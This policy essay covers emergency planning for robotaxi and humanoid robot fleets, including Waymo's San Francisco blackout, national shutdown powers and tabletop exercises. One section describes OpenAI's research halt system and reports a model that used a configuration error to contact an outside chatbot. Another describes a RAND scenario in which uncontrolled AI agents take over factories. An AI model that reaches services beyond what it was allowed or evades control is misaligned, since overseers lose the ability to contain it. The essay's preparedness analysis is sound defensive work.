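
The strongest argument for the industry is that delay can also hurt people. Human driving injures an average of about seven or eight people per 10 million miles. If Waymo's estimate of 82% fewer injury crashes is right and injuries fall by the same share, a gate that keeps its cars from driving 10 million miles means about six more people hurt. This assumes that the cars replace human drivers and are as safe in the new stage as in the old one. The freeway incidents cast doubt on the second assumption. The argument is even weaker for humanoids, which have no comparable safety record and mostly don't replace anything as dangerous as driving.

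In their comments on California's draft rules, companies also objected that listing every local road a driverless lorry might use would become unmanageable as fleets grew. The California DMV dropped that requirement and kept test permits at two years. It also used to require a report each time a car left autonomous mode, even when a test driver was just being careful, and now requires reports only of system failures. These changes seem reasonable, since a regulator that receives too many routine reports may miss the serious ones.

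Another objection is that states could set different gates, so a company might have to prove the same thing many times. This is one reason Duffy wants a national system. Companies can also fix some problems faster than a permit process can respond. Within days of the blackout, Waymo was updating its whole fleet to handle power cuts.

These are good reasons to avoid long mileage requirements at every increase in fleet size. They are weaker objections to Koopman and Cummings's proposal, because a company could demonstrate much of what it calls for in a drill lasting a few days. The company could cut the data connection to a few hundred cars on closed roads, then measure how many block the road and how long staff take to move them. If states accepted each other's results, a company would need only one drill for each fleet size.

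### OpenAI's gates for AI models

OpenAI keeps its most capable AI models on isolated computers during research, then lets staff use them for real work, then releases them to the public. Each model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

The main safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff use a model, which gives it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. Unlike with California's permits, the company itself decides whether a model moves to the next stage. An internal safety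 group can review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI has also built a central system for halting research. Each research job needs permission every time it requests output from a model, and staff or monitoring software can withdraw that permission. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to halt. If the halt system fails, it blocks all requests.

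The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026 a research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The halt system covers only research, and public services have separate shutdown arrangements, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

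### Robots already in customers' homes

A robot maker could copy much of this. It could hold a review before each wider release and let employees try the robot at home before customers do, with more supervision in the early stages. It could also put the off switch in a central system, so that stopping a robot doesn't depend on each program having its own.

The halt timing used for language models doesn't suit robots. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers 35 metres in 35 seconds, and a toppling one reaches the floor in little more than a second. Unlike a language model, a robot may be halfway down the stairs when it is cut off, so the central halt can only back up the robot's own controlled descent. Refusing every request when the halt system fails is also riskier with robots, because one broken server could stop all of them.

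Close monitoring is also harder to justify for home robots. OpenAI can check everything its research models do on its own computers, but a robot maker that did the same would be watching families through cameras in their kitchens and bedrooms. The maker could instead have the robot look for dangerous events and send a recording only when it finds one or the owner agrees, though the maker would then miss dangers that the robot failed to recognise.

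Returning to an earlier stage is the hardest part of Waymo's approach to copy. Waymo runs its own fleet, so it could take every car off the freeways at once. A humanoid in a home may belong to the customer and may be offline. If the maker tried to disable knife handovers on 5,000 home robots and 10% were offline, 500 robots would still be able to hand people knives.

One solution is to make permission for dangerous tasks expire every 24 hours unless the robot renews it. An offline robot would then lose permission to hand over knives within a day but could still walk, sit down and do safer chores. A server failure would have the same limited effect. The sales contract should say that the maker can withdraw tasks and what refund the owner would get. Otherwise, customers who paid $20,000 may try to block the change.

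Some faults will require the maker to collect the robots, and collecting 5,000 machines that weigh 70 kg each could take weeks. Until a crew arrives, each robot has to be safe to leave switched off in a living room, even if a child climbs on it.

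## Writing the operator's emergency plan

When a robot breaks down in a public place, the first person to deal with it is often a firefighter, police officer or bus driver who doesn't work for the operator. The operator's emergency plan has to let that person handle the robot quickly. It also has to settle who may halt the fleet, what the robots do if they lose contact, who collects them and who decides that they can restart.

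In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants and its hotline for emergency crews. The company had already trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until someone answers. The assistant advises the car but doesn't drive it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

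The table combines times from Waymo (2026) and *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), both filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. SFMTA wrote its comments with the city's emergency services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
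| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car blocks its way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first ask Waymo to move that car |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
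| 5:43 pm | A Waymo car is blocking a fire crew, and a dispatcher calls the hotline |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency services were already handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled cars also blocked public transport vehicles at least seven times. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

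The hotline had already failed during another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, treat the number of stops as the number of cars and say that more than 1,500 cars stalled. After over 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve a car at least 63 times.

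Waymo says the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as congestion, so it probably overstates the effect of the dark signals. But the total also omits how long each stop lasted, so a two-minute stop that is a nuisance in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance, which could lead to a death.

### What Waymo explained and what it withheld

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo blamed the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

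City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who works on the company's incident response, said its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service. The Voice of San Francisco reported that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Cooper accepted responsibility for the poor communication with the city.

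Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but that total doesn't show how many were on duty during the blackout or how many cars they were covering. In January it had also refused to give the number of stops, claiming it was confidential, but it published the figure three weeks later. A city needs the missing figures to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

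Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. In some cases, a Waymo manager said, they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less after an earthquake, when cars may ask about fallen bricks or cracked roads.

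### How the backlog forms

A calculation shows how quickly a fleet can go from prompt help to gridlock. The staffing figures are invented and don't describe Waymo. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the helpers receive 10 requests a minute. They can answer 40 a minute, so cars hardly wait.

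Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask for help after every 10 minutes of driving. With no waiting, each car would send a request every 11 minutes, including the minute spent getting help. A thousand cars would send about 91 requests a minute (1,000 ÷ 11), more than twice as many as the helpers can answer.

A queue forms, but waiting cars send no new requests, so it stops growing once requests fall to 40 a minute. With 1,000 cars, each car then sends a request every 25 minutes on average (1,000 ÷ 40). Driving takes 10 of those minutes and getting help takes one, so the average wait is 14 minutes. At any moment, 400 cars are driving, 40 are getting help and 560 are waiting.

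The operator would need about 91 helpers to keep up, and there would still be short waits when many cars requested help at once. About 110 helpers would make waiting rare. The table shows remedies other than hiring.

| Change during the blackout | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes |
| Cars ask half as often | 4 minutes |
| Each answer takes 30 seconds instead of a minute | 2 minutes |
| Half the cars park | 1.5 minutes |
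| The company doubles the helpers to 80 | 1.5 minutes |

Parking half the fleet works as well as doubling the staff, and a company can probably do it sooner. The company has to start early, though, because a car stuck in the queue may be unable to park itself.

### Triggers and the power to halt

In the example, the wait stays close to zero until cars request help about once every 24 minutes of driving, and then it rises steeply, so a long wait is a late warning. The company could instead act when requests reach 20 a minute, half of what its helpers can handle, while every car still gets a prompt answer.

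Triggers should depend on things the operator can measure itself. Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged, and PG&E's forecasts gave it reason to hope the problem would pass. A better rule would be to stop accepting new rides when requests reach half of capacity and start parking cars at three-quarters, whatever the power company predicts.

Someone on duty must be able to act on these triggers without first finding an executive. One duty manager could be allowed to pause new rides or tasks in a city, since a mistaken pause costs money but endangers few people. An order that stops every robot at once is more dangerous and should require approval from two people. The plan should name a deputy for each role, and city officials should have those people's direct numbers so that a mayor doesn't have to call the chief executive.

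The operator should send out recovery crews when it suspends service, because suspension alone does not clear the streets. Reports of robotaxi problems in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had stopped taking rides.

### Losing contact and staffing for a surge

Whether its network has failed or its helpers are busy, a robot that gets no answer needs a time limit, after which it takes the best safe option it can carry out alone. For a robotaxi, that might mean crossing the junction cautiously after one minute and parking on the next quiet street. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the blackout shows why the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could count a stop in the middle of a junction as safe.

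California's rules require a redundant communications network. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company to describe what its vehicles can do if the link fails. The operator should test that description by cutting the link. Two mobile networks may give little protection if both lose power in the same blackout.

To handle a surge in requests, the plan needs a list of trained people who can start within minutes and an order of priority for the requests. A car blocking a fire engine should come before one waiting at an empty junction. In its draft testing rules, the California DMV (2026) proposed that companies explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, but it didn't set a number.

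The emergency hotline needs its own staff. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers to the hotline. San Francisco's 31 calls took 156 minutes over about five hours, which would have kept one operator busy about half the time on average. If the calls had come at random, three dedicated operators could have answered about 98% of them immediately. A very small dedicated team might therefore have prevented the worst communication delays, though it would still have needed a way to move the cars.

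### Dallas: proving who is calling

In late May 2026, a gas explosion and fire at an apartment building in Dallas killed three people and injured five. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* reports that a deputy constable found an empty Waymo car partly blocking the fire engines' route and had to get inside to clear the street. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) adds that a remote worker delayed acting by asking for the officer's identification.

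Waymo disputes that the car blocked anyone. It told KERA (2026) that the car was making a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed freely while the officer spoke to its staff. None of these accounts shows that the delay made anyone's injuries worse, but the officer spent three and a half minutes on an empty car at a fatal fire, which is a long time.

The company had a reason to check, since an impostor could otherwise get a car moved or stopped. It could have done most of the checking before the emergency. For example, it could have given each police and fire department a code that changes daily, and given its own staff access to the car's cameras so they could see the scene. If someone in uniform asks for a car to move a few metres out of a fire engine's way, staff could move it first and verify the request afterwards, but they should check more carefully before sending a car across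 the city.

Emergency crews also need a way to stop and move a robot without making a phone call. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, the company confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). A police officer eventually got in and moved the car. A humanoid has no driver's seat, so crews need to know where its stop button is and how to drag the robot once its motors are off.

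### Recovery, evidence and restart

At the March hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to remove its cars. The operator should instead have enough crews ready for a bad day. If ten crews each took half an hour to retrieve a car, clearing 63 cars would take more than three hours. The crews also have to get through the same blocked streets, so some should wait in different parts of the city.

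Staff need to save evidence before they repair or restart anything. California requires a robotaxi to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The rule doesn't cover a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it, so an operator should also save the robot's position, its requests for help, the replies and the hotline recordings. The operator should keep a copy where the robot's next software update can't overwrite it.

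The same people shouldn't have to manage the emergency and write the reports. California companies must report details of an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours for serious cases marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. An early report can say the cause is unknown, provided the company corrects it later. A vague report is much less useful. When more than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, the official explanation was a "system failure", which wouldn't help another operator prevent the same failure.

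Waymo resumed service the day after the blackout began, except where the power was still out, but it had not finished sending its cars the software changes for power cuts. Restored power is a reason to restart, but the operator should also have to show that it could cope if the power failed again an hour later. If the fix isn't ready, the operator could restart with fewer cars and more helpers. As with a staged release, someone who isn't responsible for revenue should approve the restart.

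### Which duties are in force

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules on how robotaxi companies should work with emergency services. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California law and regulations | Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and order cars out of an emergency area within two minutes | In force since 1 July 2026 |
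| UK pilot scheme | Submit an incident management plan with an application | Open since spring 2026; the full Automated Vehicles Act follows from late 2027 |
| Texas rules | Get a licence and have an emergency response plan | In force in 2026 |
| US regulator's letter of 8 July 2026 | Fix interference with emergency crews | A warning, with no new rule |
| Representative Mullin's bill | Follow national standards for hotlines, geofences and response guides | Proposed |

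California's law, as published by FindLaw (2025), requires that someone who can see the location of all the company's cars answer the hotline within 30 seconds. That person must be able to stop a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. Each car also needs a voice link with the same time limit. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms that the matching regulations took effect in July.

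When an official marks off an emergency area with a geofence, the company has two minutes to send its cars an order to leave or stay out. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a car stuck in traffic might be unable to obey. However, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company may lose part or all of its permit if its cars break the restriction.

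Britain's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) calls for more planning before any cars arrive. A company's incident management plan should cover how it detects an incident, what it does in different scenarios, and how passengers and emergency crews can work safely afterwards. The guidance recommends one emergency contact who is available whenever a vehicle is operating or parked in public. It also makes emergency workers liable for a vehicle's movements if they take manual control. That could make a firefighter hesitate to move a car, so the operator should offer to cover the cost of honest mistakes.

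Bensley reports in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* that companies in Texas need a licence and an emergency response plan, and that the state has stronger powers to intervene. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, before the Dallas explosion that Bensley presents as the trigger, so the explosion added urgency but can't have been the original cause.

In its federal letter, NHTSA (2026) says that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and that a car unable to handle them has a functional defect. The agency promised meetings with developers by the end of July and threatened to use its existing enforcement powers. Mullin's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, would go further than California by requiring cars to comply with a geofence within two minutes, unless they are moving only to leave the area.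 Companies would also have to give local agencies and the Transportation Department guides covering earthquakes, floods, evacuations and major infrastructure failures, and the department would publish the guides online.

San Francisco wants companies to test their plans with the city, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road, and to update them as fleets grow. It also wants companies to report the number, length and location of stops. Adopting these requests would fill the largest gap in California's rules, because a company can answer a test call within 30 seconds on a quiet day and still fail in a blackout.

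### A one-page plan for a warehouse fire

All these measures concern road vehicles, so a company using humanoids indoors has to adapt them. Suppose 50 of the example robots are working in a single-storey warehouse when a fire starts. If they all sit down at once, people escaping through smoke may trip over the 70 kg machines, but if they keep walking, the smoke may block their cameras' view. The plan below gives them one minute to get out of the way, and its numbers are starting points for drills.

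| Part of the plan | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The fire alarm sounds, or anyone who sees smoke presses a wall button. Nobody waits for confirmation. |
| Authority | Any worker can stop one robot. The shift leader can stop all 50. The fire commander takes charge on arrival. |
| Robots | Put down loads clear of the exits, walk to the nearest marked bay at up to 0.5 m/s, sit and switch off the motors. If people are close or 60 seconds have passed, sit at the side of the aisle instead. |
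| Lost contact | A battery-powered transmitter sends an "all clear" signal every second. A robot that misses it for five seconds acts as if the alarm had sounded. |
| Staff | Leave the building. Never go back for a robot. |
| Fire service | The shift leader meets the crew with a paper floor plan, the last known positions of robots outside the bays, and instructions for the batteries. |
| Extra help | The maker answers the site's emergency line within 30 seconds and has two more specialists available within 15 minutes. |
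| Recovery | Once the fire commander allows it, trained pairs use trolleys to move the robots outside, away from the building. |
| Evidence | Leave the robots off. The maker copies their logs from 30 minutes before the alarm, and the site saves its camera and alarm records. |
| Reporting | The site informs the maker within an hour. If a robot may have started the fire, the maker warns every other site the same day. |
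| Restart | The safety manager decides, after checks for heat, water and battery damage. Start with one robot, then five, then the rest. |

Every robot must have a bay within 30 metres, because that is as far as a robot can walk in a minute at 0.5 m/s. The bays must also be outside the escape routes. The robots go to their bays when the "all clear" signal stops, so they do this even if a fire destroys the transmitter. The drawback is that a faulty transmitter also stops work, but only at one warehouse, and the robots still stop in a controlled way.

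The site should practise the plan with the Wi-Fi switched off and count the robots left in the aisles. If five of the 50 don't reach a bay, the site could add bays or keep robots away from the main exits. Local firefighters should take part, since they may have to find their way round a sitting robot in the dark. The site should also practise without the shift leader, because the person who knows the plan best could be among the injured.

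### What a home needs instead

A household has no shift leader, and people may be asleep when a fire starts. The residents' plan has to be very short: get out, leave the robot and call the fire service. The robot should recognise the sound of a smoke alarm, put down what it is carrying, move away from doors and stairs, and sit. If it can't get clear of the stairs, it should leave as much room as possible for people to pass. It shouldn't try to fight the fire or carry anyone unless the maker has strong evidence that it can do so safely.

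The maker has to do the work a warehouse operator would do. It needs a phone line, staffed day and night, for reports of injuries and calls from emergency services. It also needs crews who can collect a damaged robot. Visitors and firefighters won't have read the manual, so a label on the robot should show its weight, the emergency number, where the stop button is and how to disconnect the battery.

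A fault across the fleet could bring in more calls than the maker can answer. If a bad update stopped 50,000 home robots and 10% of owners phoned within an hour, the maker would receive 5,000 calls. At five minutes each, answering them in that hour would take about 420 people. Most owners would therefore have to get their instructions from a message stored on the robot in advance, in case the internet is down. The emergency line should stay separate so that someone trapped under a robot doesn't have to wait behind thousands of owners asking when their robots will work again.

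Some owners may depend on the robot to fetch medicine or help them out of bed. For them, even a robot that stops safely could cause an emergency. Before delivery, the maker should ask each of these owners to name a neighbour or carer who can come when the robot stops. The maker should then check every few months that this person is still available. If nobody can come, the owner shouldn't rely on the robot for that task.

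## Preparing governments for many robots failing at once

An operator's emergency plan covers only that operator's robots. If machines from ten makers fail on the same afternoon because they share a chip or an AI model, a government may have to step in within hours, perhaps before anyone knows the cause.

Governments have little guidance on preparing for many robots failing at once. China lists AI incidents in its national emergency plan, researchers have proposed ways to respond, and officials have practised responding to a few fictional crises. Most of this work concerns AI models in data centres and hardly mentions robots.

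### What a national plan has to settle

The first signs of a widespread failure may be too small for any one maker to notice. Suppose ten makers each record four serious falls on an average day, and a faulty chip that they all use raises each maker's count to six. A maker that averages four will see six or more about one day in five by chance, so none of the ten would treat it as a warning. An agency that added up the counts would see 60 falls instead of 40, which would happen by chance less than once a year. The agency could do this only if makers sent in their counts every day.

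Current reporting rules for the most capable AI models are slower, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU's voluntary code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

To find the cause, investigators need to know what the failing robots have in common. A national register could list each robot model's maker, software version, AI model, main chips and network, and roughly how many robots work in each region. If 90% of the failing robots use a chip found in only 30% of all robots, the chip may well be the cause. The register doesn't need to record which household owns which robot.

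It should also name someone at each maker who can stop its robots at any hour. For humanoids the list would be short, but many of the people on it would be in China, and they might be asleep or need their own government's permission to act. Other countries could require each maker to keep a local representative who can stop its robots there. American lawmakers have proposed a ban on federal use of Chinese-made robots, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Move to Ban Chinese Robots from Federal Use* (2026), but that wouldn't help with robots in shops and homes.

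The law has to specify who can order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long. Officials also need a way to reach robot makers, hospitals and recovery crews if the phone network is down. The public needs simple instructions, written in advance, on how to stop a robot and when to keep away from it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND used a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how American officials might handle such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

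The groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held top posts, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The fourth group had only current and former officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The group had to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

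The second half was set a week later. Investigators had found that the attackers were AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that nobody controlled them. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown. Participants reviewed their earlier advice and decided what to do next.

In every run, the response depended on whom participants blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could have made the crisis much worse.

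Participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Every group wanted to shut down affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. The groups did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need to know which machines were deployed and get help from many companies, some abroad. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches in the machines because an attacker might already control the software.

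They also had no plan to follow. Participants said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already urged the US government to create an AI emergency unit, hold regular drills and decide which agency does what. After a separate simulation in Washington in April 2025, participant Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan that covered every possible threat.

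The two groups that discussed public messaging disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others warned that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The second view seems a safer default, since most people can't tell a hijacked robot from one carrying medicine, and attacking a 70 kg machine is dangerous.

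### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila used the same two-part format with senior officials in three European countries. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members, according to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). They faced a fictional crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, an AI model the government had funded, for cyberattacks. In the second half, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download and run. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no such influence over copies of the new model.

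The published summary doesn't mention robots, but several of the problems it describes would also arise with them. Participants spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They also hesitated to act against a company that the state had backed, since this meant admitting a mistake and hurting a valuable business. A government that had subsidised a national robot maker would be tempted to delay for the same reasons.

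The American groups worried mainly about who was attacking and how to stop the machines, while the European groups worried more about when to declare an emergency and how to get reliable information from a company. A plan for robots has to deal with all four problems.

### What a few exercises can show

Exercises like these are useful for finding questions that no participant can answer, such as who would phone a foreign robot maker at night. They can't show how likely the crisis is, because the scenario is invented, or whether a proposed remedy would work. Nobody in the Robot Insurgency exercises tried to stop a real robot, and RAND's description of the participants doesn't mention anyone from a robot maker.

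Some findings also follow from how the organisers wrote the scenario. RAND asked participants to decide how to respond without knowing who was behind the attack, so it isn't surprising that they wanted better ways to find out. The doubts about shutdowns are more informative, because they came up in all four runs, including the one where every participant was a current or former official. But most participants in the other three runs were analysts, who may know less about what the government can do.

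Something important can easily go unnoticed in only four runs. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise a response. If one group in four would normally think of this, all four groups in a series would miss it about a third of the time (0.75⁴).

The choice of scenarios can also distort a plan. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning concerned terrorism, which skewed its list of what to prepare. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that could spread without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

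Their remedy is to choose a few yes-or-no features and write a scenario for every combination. For robots, the features might be whether someone caused the failure deliberately, whether it affects more than one maker's robots, and whether the phone network still works, which gives eight scenarios. Robot Insurgency covers a deliberate attack on many makers' machines, and the San Francisco blackout was an accident that mainly affected one company. Planners would still need to rehearse an accident that affects many makers' robots while the phones are down, as might happen in an earthquake.

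Planners can then ask which abilities would help in most of the scenarios. In a trial using AI crisis scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues found that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. Stopping AI systems already in use was needed less often but could be decisive. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking mainly illustrates the method.

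### Plans on paper

China has gone furthest in planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, though the AI entry doesn't single out robots. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Guidelines from September 2025 set out four levels of severity and four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But they cover generative AI services, such as chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophes underdeveloped.

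In Europe, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) made recommendations in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for cases where people can no longer restrain an AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They want governments to agree on a definition of these incidents and their warning signs, protect whistleblowers, and consider making incident reports mandatory. Developers would prepare ways to contain a model quickly and practise using them. The report's summary doesn't mention robots.

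In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists robots, data centres, networks, factories and electricity as five things that an out-of-control AI might depend on. He sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic a response they justify. The last column of the table adds examples for robots.

| Class | Response | Possible use with robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, at most closing one data centre | A maker isolates one faulty fleet |
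| 1 | Restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | A government disables or recalls robots from several makers |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power | A government cuts electricity to robot factories and charging stations |

Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for preventing an even worse outcome, because losing power, food and medical supplies could harm billions of people.

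The response also depends on whether the AI is working against people. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a crash, which are meant to be easy to reset. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had verified that it was safe to relax it, because hidden copies of the AI could otherwise start up again. Applied to robots, this would require a maker to prove it had removed an intruder from its servers before its machines went back to work.

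Gruetzemacher wants the circuit-breaker to disconnect the AI if the breaker itself fails. If robots used this design, or one like OpenAI's halt system, a single faulty server could stop thousands of them.

His scheme also covers only AI systems outside anyone's control. A bad chip could stop just as many robots and would not be covered, though it seems a more likely cause. A robot plan should therefore be based on the effects of a failure, so that officials can act before they know the cause. For example, it could take effect when 1% of the robots from two or more makers stop unexpectedly within an hour. That figure would need adjusting after drills and false alarms.

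### Shutdown powers in America and Britain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. One trigger is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, though its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

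The bill doesn't name robots, but its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously. The bill applies only if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A company whose system took less computing to develop would be exempt, however many robots it sold. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if robots are blocking ambulances.

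In Britain, an amendment from the MP Alex Sobel, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers shut down data centres or the AI systems they run, and would require secure communication channels and regular drills. The government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, arguing that dangerous models would remain available abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

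That argument is weaker for robots, because a robot in Leeds can physically injure only people near it. Stopping it protects them even if the same model keeps running elsewhere. But closing British data centres might not stop the robot, since its software could run on the machine itself or on a server in another country. Governments therefore need powers over the robot, its local operator and its foreign maker. In October the British government proposed powers over AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), though enforcing them abroad could be difficult.

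### Testing a mass shutdown order

Suppose a minister hears that attackers may have taken over some of the country's robots and orders every robot to stop immediately. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the minister should ask first.

There are 6,000 robotaxis on the road and 200 recovery crews, each of which can clear two cars an hour. If every car stops in its lane, clearing them takes 15 hours, and the crews have to get through the blocked streets. If the cars park first and 5% fail to find a space, clearing the remaining 300 takes 45 minutes.

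One hospital has 20 delivery robots that make 80 trips an hour with medicines, samples and linen. Its five spare porters can make 20 an hour. If the robots all stop and one delivery in ten is urgent, the porters can easily handle the eight urgent trips an hour, but only if staff know which deliveries those are. Staff also need a way to open the stopped robots and remove what is inside.

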